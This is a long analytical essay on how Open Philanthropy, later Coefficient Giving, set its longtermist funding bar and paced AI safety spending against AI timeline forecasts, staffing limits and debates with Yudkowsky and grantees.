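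About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant money from those 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would have passed. In the comments, Haydn Belfield counted 142 longtermist grants in the public database for roughly that period, worth about $235 million. By that count, the new bar would have excluded between $70 million and $140 million. The ten largest grants made up over half of the total, and the largest, $38.9 million to CSET in August 2021, was 17% of it. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how the team leads ranked a few big grants and are a poor guide to a small applicant's chances.

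The guess about the longtermist share affected the budget more than the choice of horizon did. With a 30% share and a 50-year horizon, the formula gives annual longtermist spending of 1.6% of Open Philanthropy's total capital. A 50% share raises this by two thirds, while a 20-year horizon raises it by less than half. Both changes together give 4%. The share was provisional, because Open Philanthropy had not yet decided how to divide its capital between portfolios when it set the bar.

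Karnofsky also wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate of 8%, so the new bar implied spending about 4% of the longtermist capital a year. That is less than the assumed 5% return, so the capital would have kept growing at first. If Belfield's count is about right, Open Philanthropy had been making $157 million of longtermist grants a year. That is 4% of about $3.9 billion, which is close to the capital figure in the table.

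The starting rate was low partly because Karnofsky expected good opportunities to grow faster than the capital for a few years. Berger later estimated that growth at 50% a year. If it had continued and Open Philanthropy had kept up with it, spending would have doubled in less than two years, and a plan that looks patient would have become fairly aggressive. Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise despite the higher bar, but AI grants fell in 2023.

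### Why Karnofsky used a budget instead of estimated value

Karnofsky agreed that another method was better in theory. A funder would estimate how much each possible grant, now or in later years, would improve the long-run future per dollar, perhaps measured by how much it would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. The funder would then make a grant today only if that grant beat the least valuable one it would ever otherwise make. Karnofsky had tried this approach and seen other attempts, but they hadn't produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to follow over his informal judgment. He thought that doing it well would take far more time, which he preferred to use for finding and assessing grants.

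Open Philanthropy used estimated value to set the bar for its other portfolio, global health and wellbeing. According to Berger, it roughly doubled that bar after the market fall. Each dollar then had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is equivalent to about $50 for an extra year of healthy life. When Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked whether the longtermist bar had doubled or tripled, Karnofsky had no good answer. He said the difficulty of putting such numbers on longtermist grants was a large part of the reason for ranking them instead.

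A ranking puts grants in order but can't by itself determine how much to spend. The budget determines how far down the list funding goes. If all the grants became twice as valuable because transformative AI was closer than people had thought, their order would stay the same. An estimate of the grants' value would have to account for when transformative AI will arrive, because a safety grant that produces results too late is worth much less.

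The expected date of transformative AI would affect whether to spend money now or save it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that grants are equally good this year and next, that savings grow 5% a year, and that money is useless for safety once transformative AI has arrived. If h is the probability that it arrives within the year, keeping a dollar is better than spending it when 1.05 × (1 − h) is more than 1, so h must be below 4.8%. A constant 4.8% chance each year would put the median arrival about 14 years away.

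Cotra's 2022 figures put the annual chance of transformative AI at about 2% before 2030, 4.4% from 2030 to 2036 and 6.4% from 2036 to 2040. So even after she moved her median date ten years earlier, the risk of being too late didn't outweigh a 5% return until the mid-2030s. A value-based bar wouldn't necessarily have given Open Philanthropy a reason to hurry.

The most important assumption here is that grants are equally good in both years, but there are reasons to think either year could be better. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, explains why some kinds of work are more valuable early and others late. Training researchers is better done early because it can lead to more work every year afterwards, as is research that has to happen in sequence. Work on the details of a particular AI system is better done late, because nobody can yet see what the system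 will look like. If a field-building grant loses 10% of its value when delayed by a year, a 5% return is not enough to justify waiting, even if AI is certain not to arrive that year.

Karnofsky had good reason to distrust such calculations when the answer depends on numbers like that 10%. But the method he describes doesn't use Open Philanthropy's timeline forecasts as an input, even though the team had spent years producing probabilities for particular dates. The forecasts could still have influenced how team leads ranked grants or how he changed the merged list. He didn't publish the list, and one grantee said that grantees weren't told their tiers. Some readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish it, while others argued that people would mistake a judgment of one grant for a judgment of the whole organisation. Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether AI grants moved up relative to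 biosecurity grants.

### Whether a 20-year horizon fits the timelines

Karnofsky published the new bar almost six months after Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The table shows how much of the starting capital would remain in three later years under different plans, again assuming a 5% real return. The last row gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI arriving by each year.

| Plan starting in 2023 | Left in 2030 | Left in 2036 | Left in 2040 |
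|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of starting capital a year, with no growth | 108% | 118% | 126% |
| Spend down over 50 years | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Spend down over 20 years | 75% | 46% | 22% |
| Spend down over 10 years | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Cotra's probability of transformative AI | 15% | 35% | 50% |

The 20-year plan fits Cotra's median, since most of the money would be spent by 2040. The 50-year plan doesn't fit it, at least for money meant to make the arrival of AI safer, because nearly nine tenths would still be unspent then. Neither plan suits people who expect AI much sooner. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outperform the top human experts at remote work in the early 2030s, when even the 20-year plan would still have well over half its money.

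At the time, one reader, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, asked Karnofsky why he had chosen 20 and 50 years, and whether Open Philanthropy should consider spending at least the AI portion in five to ten years. Cirstea hadn't seen it change its spending plans in response to shorter timelines, even after Cotra shortened hers. Another reader, Robi Rahman, thought it made no sense to fund 50 years of alignment research if artificial general intelligence was coming in 20.

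Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that a spend-down in under 20 years would not obviously be right even for someone whose median was well under 20 years. He gave three reasons:

- Extra money could be especially useful in a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when people would understand the situation much better.
- Even a 10–25% chance of longer timelines would provide some justification for keeping money back.
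- Having looked through the ranked list, he didn't think that the grants just below the bar were good enough to justify lowering it.

The last reason is the strongest, because it rests on proposals he had seen. It also explains why the horizon mattered less than you might expect from the argument over it. Spending was at about half the 20-year rate, so a 10-year horizon would have raised a spending limit that Open Philanthropy hadn't reached. To spend more, it would have had to lower the bar or find better grants. But this reasoning is partly circular, because a grant is "good enough" only by comparison with what the money could do later, and shorter timelines reduce the value of waiting.

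The argument from crunch time depends on how much money a funder can use well quickly. Davidson's median estimate was three years between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it, which suggests that there might be some time. A funder that spent 20% of its remaining capital in each of those years would still have about half of it at the end. Karnofsky advised individual donors to consider setting money aside in investments likely to gain value if AI became much more capable. He expected safety research to become more expensive as it required large AI models, so a bigger reserve could be useful. However, a funder with a large reserve still can't hire researchers with years of experience if nobody has trained them.

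### Models of optimal spending on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022) did try to model the best spending schedule in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published two to three weeks before FTX collapsed. They concluded that funders who cared about AI risk should together spend at least 5% of their capital on it each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the actual rate was 3% at most.

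In the model, a funder divides its money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence spending both have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces only 23% more progress that year, and doubling the influence budget produces 15% more influence. Influence fades with a half-life of about three years. Accumulated research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

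The funder then chooses the schedule that maximises the sum, over all future years, of:

p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt)

Here p(t) is the probability that artificial general intelligence arrives in year t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives that year. The discount rate d, which Cook and Corlouer set at 2%, allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. The table gives the approximate average share of capital to spend each year until 2030.

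| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–7% |

With a 2040 median, the results range from 8% to 18%, so Karnofsky's 20-year rate of 8% is at the bottom of the range and his starting rate of 4% is well below it. Cook and Corlouer also tested spending a constant 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence. Compared with this, the best schedule raised the chance of success, in relative terms, by at least 15% with a 2040 median and medium difficulty, at least 39% with a 2030 median, and under 2% with a 2050 median and a hard problem. In the model, spending slowly is a serious mistake mainly for a funder that should expect AI within a decade.

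Cook and Corlouer also included a warning period before AI arrives, similar to Karnofsky's crunch time. They assumed that funders could spend only 10% of their money in a six-month warning period, or 20% in a one-year period. The warning period greatly improved the chance of success but, to their surprise, also increased the best rate of spending beforehand. When Karnofsky gave his crunch-time argument, Cook agreed that it was in line with the model. The results support having money and a plan ready for a late emergency, but they don't support spending less in the meantime.

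These numbers deserve only moderate weight. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". It leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, which he and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also treats the returns to spending as fixed, although they suspected that funders were held back by having too few staff to vet grants and too few projects that could use a lot of money. Over half of the $32 billion they attributed to the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, and that money soon vanished. In the model, a much poorer funder saves for longer because it needs more money to reach the steep part of the curve.

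An earlier, simpler model gave lower spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best policy is to invest everything while AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, start spending about 3% a year once the median date is no more than a few decades away, and slow down again if that date passes without AI. According to *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, which discusses the same model, the rate never exceeds 5% even with aggressive timelines. One reason for the difference is that money left over after AI arrives still does good in this model, while Cook and Corlouer gave it no value.

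The recommended spending rates in two published models ranged from 3% to 35% a year, depending on the assumptions. This supports Karnofsky's complaint that formal estimates were not yet reliable enough to follow. Both models imply that a funder should spend faster when AI is closer, which Karnofsky left to judgment in his calculation.

### The division between the portfolios

Karnofsky's provisional range of 30–50% ran from roughly the share that longtermist work had received so far to the minimum that Open Philanthropy had once planned. In early 2018, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for longtermist work, and the donors repeated this in Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*. By the end of 2022, about 70% of the money had gone to the global health and wellbeing portfolio and 30% to longtermist causes. To reach an even split without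 reducing its other grants, Open Philanthropy would have had to recommend 2.3 times as much in longtermist grants. The low share was consistent with the 2018 plan, which covered all the capital Open Philanthropy would ever give away, so the longtermist portfolio could catch up later. But the most favourable view of longtermist work that Open Philanthropy had published, which predated the AI reports, had not determined its spending.

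As its longtermist programmes matured and its assets shrank, Open Philanthropy decided in the autumn of 2022 to reconsider how it split funding between longtermist and other work. Berger planned to finish 2023 with an updated "house view" on the allocation and a process for reviewing it. Karnofsky didn't lead this review, and in March 2023 he went on leave to work directly on AI safety. Staff were to recommend an allocation to Tuna and Moskovitz, who became more closely involved in Open Philanthropy's decisions around this time.

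The review delayed Open Philanthropy's work on lead poisoning. By March 2023 it was about to look for someone to run a programme on lead and other public health regulation, but it waited because nobody knew what the budget would be. It did not give the work its own budget until six months later. Berger came to regard the long delay on lead as a mistake.

He explains the outcome in his review of 2023. The staff concluded that extra money would probably do more good in the longtermist portfolio, by then called Global Catastrophic Risks, if Open Philanthropy could find good enough grants. Two of the main reasons concerned money. Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. Without the fund, the total it expected donors to spend on these risks fell by more than half. Where Open Philanthropy lacks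 clear data, it assumes that the benefit of spending grows with the logarithm of the amount, so the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the total and doubles if expected funding halves.

The fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets also favoured catastrophic risks. In global health, many grants are about equally cost-effective and sit close to the bar, so a small rise in the bar excludes a lot of them. Berger thinks grants on catastrophic risks vary much more, with some far above the bar and others far below, so the same rise should exclude fewer. This seems to conflict with Karnofsky's exercise, in which the new bar excluded about 45% of recent longtermist grant money. Both could be right if the longtermist bar rose much more than the global health bar, which roughly doubled. Nobody can check this, because Open Philanthropy had no measure of how far the longtermist bar had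 moved.

The remaining reason was AI. Politicians and journalists had started to take its risks seriously, which made progress on policy look more achievable, while other philanthropists were still giving little. Berger had also come to expect AI to have larger effects because of the rapid advances of the previous two years. He doesn't cite a report on timelines, risk or takeoff as a reason for the new allocation, but this is the clearest public example of a changed belief about AI helping to move money between the portfolios.

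Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. It cut its support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, from $350 million in 2022, and planned to maintain or increase its own global health and wellbeing programmes. Berger doesn't give a new percentage split. If 30% of the 2022 grants had been longtermist, in line with the historical split, doubling that part alone would raise its share to 46%. The cut to GiveWell's charities would bring it above half, roughly the share Open Philanthropy had expected in 2018.

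Open Philanthropy would not lower the bar to reach the doubling target, at least for the time being. If the supply of good grants stopped growing, it would have to choose between accepting weaker ones and moving the money to other causes, and it had not decided which. Berger expected to revisit the allocation before the end of 2026. In his next annual review, he wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the spending rate needed to use up its money within its founders' lifetimes, so the overall pace still depended on the donors' lifespans, not on a forecast date for AI.

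## Why AI spending did not grow faster

In March 2025, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its spending on technical AI safety, the research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It had committed roughly $50 million to such projects in 2024. He said it was now "playing catchup".

He said this was mainly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. He admitted that the organisation had then been slow to see how progress in AI was changing the likely returns. More capable models allowed researchers to start testing predictions about dangerous behaviour that had previously been theoretical.

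Berger was assessing 2024 and, in general terms, the years before it. He doesn't blame the timelines reports or say that a distant median date led anyone to hold money back. Both of his reasons could have applied at an organisation that fully expected AI to arrive soon.

### Who made the grants

The technical safety programme changed hands several times, according to Cotra's *New roles on my team* (2023) and Berger's later account.

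| Period | Who handled technical safety grants |
|---|---|
| Early years | Daniel Dewey, joined by Catherine Olsson by about 2019 |
| About 2020 to 2021 | Nick Beckstead, with Dewey, Olsson and half of Asya Bergal's time |
| 2021 to late 2022 | No single lead; Karnofsky took the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones |
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Cotra, with no team |
| October 2023 to late 2024 | Cotra, with Max Nadeau as her first hire |
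| From late 2024 | Peter Favaloro, with a new team |

Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson all left in 2021, within about a year of Cotra's timelines report and around the time Carlsmith released his draft on power-seeking AI. Their departures left the programme without its full-time staff when the research was supposed to be informing its work.

Cotra started making grants in the autumn of 2022. After FTX collapsed, she spent the next few months making emergency grants to people who had been counting on its money, and began running a normal programme only in late January 2023. Karnofsky, her manager, went on leave on March 8. Berger writes that the organisation had been discussing how to run without him since 2018. Karnofsky came back as Director of AI Strategy, but by October the AI teams no longer reported to him and he no longer approved grants. He left in 2024.

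In October 2023, Open Philanthropy had eight people working on building up the field, five on biosecurity, five on AI governance, and two, Cotra and Nadeau, on technical safety. Nadeau had joined a week earlier. Cotra hadn't had time to invite applications or get to know academics who might take up safety research. She took a sabbatical in September 2024 and decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with long experience of technical safety to replace her, found nobody, and gave the job to Favaloro, who had earlier helped model how fast it should spend on near-termist causes.

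### Researchers as grantmakers

Many of the people who led Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking had been researchers there. Beckstead had led the worldview investigations team, Cotra had written its main timelines report, and Muehlhauser, who has run governance grants since about 2019, had written the long report on consciousness. Research could therefore have shaped grants through the people who did it, even if no grant write-up cited a report.

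The clearest example is a programme that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours. She approved renewals and referrals fairly quickly, using signs such as an applicant's research record. She put more effort into a call for benchmarks that test AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. The call described a good benchmark in detail and pushed applicants to make their tasks much harder and more realistic. It led to about $25 million in grants, and a companion call for other evidence of AI's effects added $2–3 million. By Berger's figures, about half of the technical safety money committed in 2024 went to benchmarks.

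These grants paid for evidence about how quickly AI was advancing, which was also the subject of Cotra's research. In a question-and-answer session she and her colleagues held in October 2023, Cotra said that well over half the value of that year's projects would probably come from showing that models had dangerous capabilities or had become misaligned during normal training. A grantmaker with a different background might have chosen other work. But her appointment isn't good evidence that Open Philanthropy planned to use the research to guide its grants, because the programme had gone about a year without a lead.

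Cotra wanted grantmakers who understood the technical case for each project. She acknowledged that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much, spread over ten areas, with far less effort. She had not fully worked out what such a programme would look like, which made hiring difficult. She also struggled to delegate, and thought she might have got through the benchmark grants faster alone. After Karnofsky left, the remaining leaders knew less about AI than he did and had less time to argue with her about the plan. They let her try it, and she says it "was not a wild success".

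By her account, the difficulty in hiring that Berger gave as his first reason came partly from a shortage of suitable people, but also from how Open Philanthropy had set up the job.

### What has to happen before a forecast becomes a grant

A funder who believes AI will arrive soon can make grants only if there are projects to fund, someone with time to assess them, and some idea of which work would help. Muehlhauser's governance programme lacked the last of these. He told the same session that he had been very unclear about his strategy for several years. His priorities kept shifting, and he felt it was risky to hire people for jobs that might disappear. By 2022 he had far more work than he could do and had to hire anyway. He now considers the delay a mistake and wishes he had started expanding the team by 2021 at the latest.

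Muehlhauser's problem was working out which policies to support, and a shorter timeline would have made that more urgent without solving it. Open Philanthropy had a similar problem in information security. It recognised early that people might steal the files containing a trained AI model, but Berger says that no one on staff was clearly responsible for the subject in recent years, and he thinks the organisation was probably too slow to hire for it.

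Worry about AI can also draw people away from grantmaking. Muehlhauser said that Dewey and Olsson left for more direct work, and that it was hard to find technical people who preferred making grants to doing research. Karnofsky also moved to direct work, on safety standards for AI companies.

Still, staff numbers don't put a fixed limit on spending. Berger reports that the number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks only doubled between 2019 and 2022, while their grantmaking grew more than sevenfold, so each person was responsible for over three and a half times as much. Cotra estimated that technical safety grants came to about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 by October. She noted that this was considerably more than in the several years before, when the programme had more staff. That can't be true of every earlier year if grants count in full when awarded, because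 the 2021 grants to CHAI and Redwood alone came to about $21 million. But her estimates suggest that a tiny team can keep spending steady.

A small team can spend a lot by making large grants to organisations it already knows, but it has less time to find new grantees, carefully assess unfamiliar applicants and check what past grants achieved. Cotra listed all of these as things a good team should do but hers could not.

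### Whether the shortage was a choice

A funder convinced that AI was close could have hired sooner, lowered its bar or created the organisations it couldn't find. Open Philanthropy's staff concede much of this argument when it comes to hiring. Eli Rose, who worked on building the field, said his team would often have hired nobody in the rounds he was involved in if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable. He guessed, without much confidence, that the team's hiring standard had been somewhat too high. Muehlhauser had seen much the same in about four rounds of his own.

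Open Philanthropy also chose its pay levels, aiming by default for the 75th percentile of salaries at large foundations. A reader pointed out that some nonprofits paid technical safety researchers up to about $400,000. Philip Zealley of the recruiting team agreed that the comparison was relevant, and said Open Philanthropy had moderately raised the advertised pay and would set up a separate scale for technical roles. A $400,000 salary is 1.6% of the $25 million that Cotra recommended in her first year, so higher pay would have been cheap if it had brought in another good grantmaker. But it might not have been enough, since some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

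Hiring also takes time to affect grants. Cotra began recruiting soon after January 2023, and Nadeau arrived in October. The large public hiring round that autumn advertised more than 20 positions, and in March 2024 Berger expected it to fill 10 to 15 of them. To spend much more in 2023, Open Philanthropy would have had to start hiring in 2021 or 2022. It already had Cotra's forecast by then, and the departures of 2021 had made the need obvious.

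The case for a lower bar is weaker. Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held technical safety back too much. But when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

The same argument recurred in May 2026, after spending had risen sharply. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. One reader, Scott, doubted this and named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. He also described how another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions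 of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the other fund should stop if it doesn't.

A grantmaker from Coefficient Giving replied that organisations it liked could still be short of money for several reasons:

- Some were trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving.
- Some could do good with more money, but not enough to meet the bar.
- Some had only recently become able to use more, and staff couldn't re-examine every grantee every few months.
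- Some were waiting for a review that nobody had time to do.

More staff would deal with the last two problems. The second results from the funding bar, which Coefficient Giving could lower without hiring anyone. The reply also said that new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field lacked and recruiting founders to fill those gaps, which takes far more time and knowledge than responding to applications.

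In 2023, Open Philanthropy could also create grantees by funding new organisations, but Cotra held people who wanted to found one to a higher standard than those who wanted money for training or academic research. She did so partly because new organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications, and partly because no senior person had had time to settle a policy on funding them.

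### Spending after 2023

In early 2025, Favaloro's team invited researchers to propose technical safety projects and planned to give them at least $40 million within a few months. It also simplified how it approved these grants. Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives totals for a wider category that also includes security and building the field.

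| Year | Technical AI safety, $ million | Technical safety, security and field-building, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 25 | |
| 2023 | about 25 by October | |
| 2024 | 46 | 168 |
| 2025 | 157 | 351 |
| 2026 | | on track for over 1,000 |

The wider totals aren't comparable with the grants database's narrower count of $46 million for 2023. They may also leave out governance. In *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants for 2025, but the wider AI total and that year's $65 million for biosecurity add up to only $416 million.

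In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research was to get more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI $68 million over three, so some of the 2026 total pays for work in later years.

### What changed

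New in-house analysis is the least likely explanation for the increase. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left in 2025, before the fastest growth. Berger was glad that other organisations now did this kind of research, but he saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan. He was considering rebuilding an AI research team to help close it.

Berger says he changed his mind in response to AI's progress. He had spent most of his time at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and was at first sceptical that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year for the last few years, part of him had expected progress to slow, and it hadn't. By March 2026 he was struck by how much better people with short timelines had predicted events than he had. His evidence included measurements by METR and Epoch AI, so outside research also contributed.

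Emily Oehlsen, who took over the AI work in March 2025, gives similar reasons. Her AI timelines had shortened because of rapid gains in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. She also expected many new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for their money. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

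Hiring helps explain the growth in 2025, which came soon after Favaloro built his team, but it explains less of the growth in 2026. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically, because creating new organisations would take up scarce staff time. Six months later it was on course to almost triple, which is too fast for hiring to be the main cause. Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and let most grants go ahead with the approval of one person besides the investigator. It approved one $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, 12 days after the first conversation. It was also making much larger grants, and most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that it had ever made dated from 2026.

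Oehlsen still called staff time the main limit, but these changes show that how much a given team can spend depends partly on how much checking its leaders require. Open Philanthropy could have relaxed its procedures years earlier, but it would have had fewer good places to send the money, since Redwood had almost no track record in 2021 and much of the most promising research wasn't yet possible.

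That last obstacle had begun to disappear by October 2023. Cotra wrote then that most of her grants had gone to groups that didn't exist before 2021 or to research that had only recently become practical. She thought technical safety giving was far too low and could easily double or more with extra staff. According to Berger, the organisation recognised in early 2025 that the field was now short of money and people rather than useful ideas.

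## Whether the reports governed the funding

Berger blames the slow growth of AI spending on hiring problems and disappointing grants, while Yudkowsky blames Open Philanthropy's beliefs. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argues that two views controlled its funding until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: that the median date for AI was at least 30 years away, and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was under 10%. He makes the same charge against the wider effective altruism movement, especially its members in Oxford, and says that both Open Philanthropy and the movement promoted these views at the expense of sounder ones.

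His examples are Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. He recalls staff telling him that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of funding, and that its applications should address them. He also recalls that most leaders who disagreed with Cotra's date expected AI later than she did.

Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had held real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT. He would also accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind promoting such views. Evidence that staff had debated other opinions, published them on forums or invited dissenters to give talks would not be enough.

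It makes sense to ask about power, since a funder can easily let people argue. But the test leaves out a third possibility, that a grantmaker who thinks AI is probably 40 years away might still spend most of the budget on the chance that it is ten years away. That grantmaker would hold the belief Yudkowsky objects to without basing the grants on it.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky, who had overseen the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied that the best public record of his timelines for that period was a 2021 post. In it he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100. His median was about ten years later than Cotra's, as Yudkowsky had remembered. By the time of the exchange, he thought transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier estimates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable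 the change was.

Karnofsky's view of the danger fits the charge less well. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, he first wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. A reader of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* found the statement. Yudkowsky objected that "takeover" might include good outcomes, but another reader was fairly sure that Karnofsky had meant something catastrophic.

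Karnofsky also denied that bad predictions meant bad decisions. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock but doesn't need a full forecast of its price. He had thought a 10–50% chance of AI by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently. He recalled spending a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three, and making sure it took the best opportunities for each case.

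He thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. Some also treated the amount of money paid out as a goal in itself, and he wouldn't have wanted more of that attitude even if AI had been a year away.

### The replies from grantees

One of the most detailed replies came from someone who had worked at CHAI and been interviewed by the research group AI Impacts in 2019. These details point to Rohin Shah, now a safety researcher at DeepMind, who was a doctoral student at CHAI at the time of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). The respondent accepted Yudkowsky's summary of what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020, a median AI timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin, but said it left out a great deal.

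Shah nevertheless thought these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research. He argued that people almost always prefer to act on earlier dates and higher risks because they can do more to change the outcome in those cases. He credited Open Philanthropy with putting a lot of effort into the possibility of AI within two decades when the vast majority of people thought it was far off.

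Shah attributed a similar argument to "Buck", evidently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris's impression was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrived sooner and posed a higher risk than in Yudkowsky's two figures. He said many staff also held such views. He thought Open Philanthropy would have "massively changed" its grants if its policy had been to do whatever was best if AI was over 30 years away and the risk was under 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 remark about AI's priority to support the claim about dates, but offered no document for the claim about risk.

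If Shlegeris is right, the two central estimates did not control the funding. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He asked what would have happened if Open Philanthropy hadn't existed, and said it looked to him as though only ChatGPT had made people take the danger seriously. Shlegeris asked whether this meant his own claims were irrelevant. They are relevant to Yudkowsky's original question, which was who or what directed the money. Whether the world would have been better off without Open Philanthropy is a much larger question, which evidence about its grants can only partly answer.

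### Why a distant median can still favour early projects

A grant's value depends on how likely a scenario is and how much good the grant would do in it. Suppose a funder is choosing between two kinds of safety project, one that helps only if transformative AI arrives within 15 years and one that helps only if it arrives after that.

Assume, as Berger does where he lacks data, that the benefit of spending grows with its logarithm. If x is the amount spent on one kind of project, p is the probability of its scenario and U measures how useful the work would be in that scenario, the next dollar does p × U / x of good. The funder stops when this falls to its funding bar, b:

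x = p × U / b

U / b is therefore what the funder would spend if it were certain of the scenario. Suppose that amount is $250 million a year for early projects but only $25 million for later ones, because other people will have time to do much of that work.

| Chance of AI within 15 years | Early projects, $ million | Later projects, $ million | Total, $ million | Share for early projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
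| 10% | 25 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 53% |
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 70 | 71% |
| 40% | 100 | 15 | 115 | 87% |

All three funders think AI will probably take longer than 15 years, and the median estimate of any of them could be 30 years away. Yet each gives most of its money to early projects, the pattern Shlegeris describes.

The totals are much more sensitive to the forecast. The funder that estimates a 40% chance spends 2.4 times as much as the one that estimates 10%, and four times as much on early projects. So the argument supports Open Philanthropy's choice of projects better than the size of its AI budget. Karnofsky's trader has the same difficulty. Knowing that a stock is cheap may be enough reason to buy it, but how much to buy depends on how likely it is to rise.

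If a funder's total is fixed, a change in p alters only how the funder divides it. Open Philanthropy's total was not fixed, but until 2022 it had more money for AI than its staff could give away, so a higher estimate of p might not have raised spending at once. It would have given the organisation more reason to recruit grantmakers and help start new groups. If long timelines did hold back its AI work, they probably did so by slowing these efforts, which take years to affect grant totals. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that this had happened, and the grantmakers who later regretted hiring slowly gave other reasons.

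The example also depends on the assumption that early projects are ten times as useful. If the funder would spend only $25 million on early projects when certain that AI would arrive early, and the same on later projects when certain that it would arrive later, a 20% chance of early arrival justifies $5 million for early projects and $20 million for later ones. Early projects probably have some advantage, since fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives early, but they may not finish in time. Neither Shah nor Shlegeris estimated the size of the advantage.

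A higher estimate of the risk could also change which projects to fund. If ruin is likely by default, persuading governments and the public to slow AI down may be worth more than another research grant. Shah said he didn't know whether Open Philanthropy was willing to fund such efforts to change public opinion, though he mostly didn't recall many such projects being ready for funding in 2020. His argument about technical grants therefore doesn't answer this part of Yudkowsky's charge.

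### People with other views

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people who disagreed with the two figures had power over funding. On risk, the best example is Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, he wrote that his "inside view" since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. An inside view is what someone concludes from the arguments alone, before allowing for other people's opinions. His overall view was more agnostic and had not always been as strong as "probably", but it still suggests a figure well above 10%.

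Muehlhauser published this account long after the period it covers, and Karnofsky was still senior to him, but he chose which governance projects to investigate and recommend. He also said that AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and never decided by majority vote. A critic replied that, until late 2023, staff had told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them considered much better than average. If both are right, the prevailing opinion strongly influenced grant decisions, but individual grantmakers could still act on their own views.

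Cotra's own grantmaking is a narrower example on timelines. She began making grants in the autumn of 2022, soon after moving her median timeline to about 2040. This gave her a say over millions of dollars, although she made most of her grants after ChatGPT came out.

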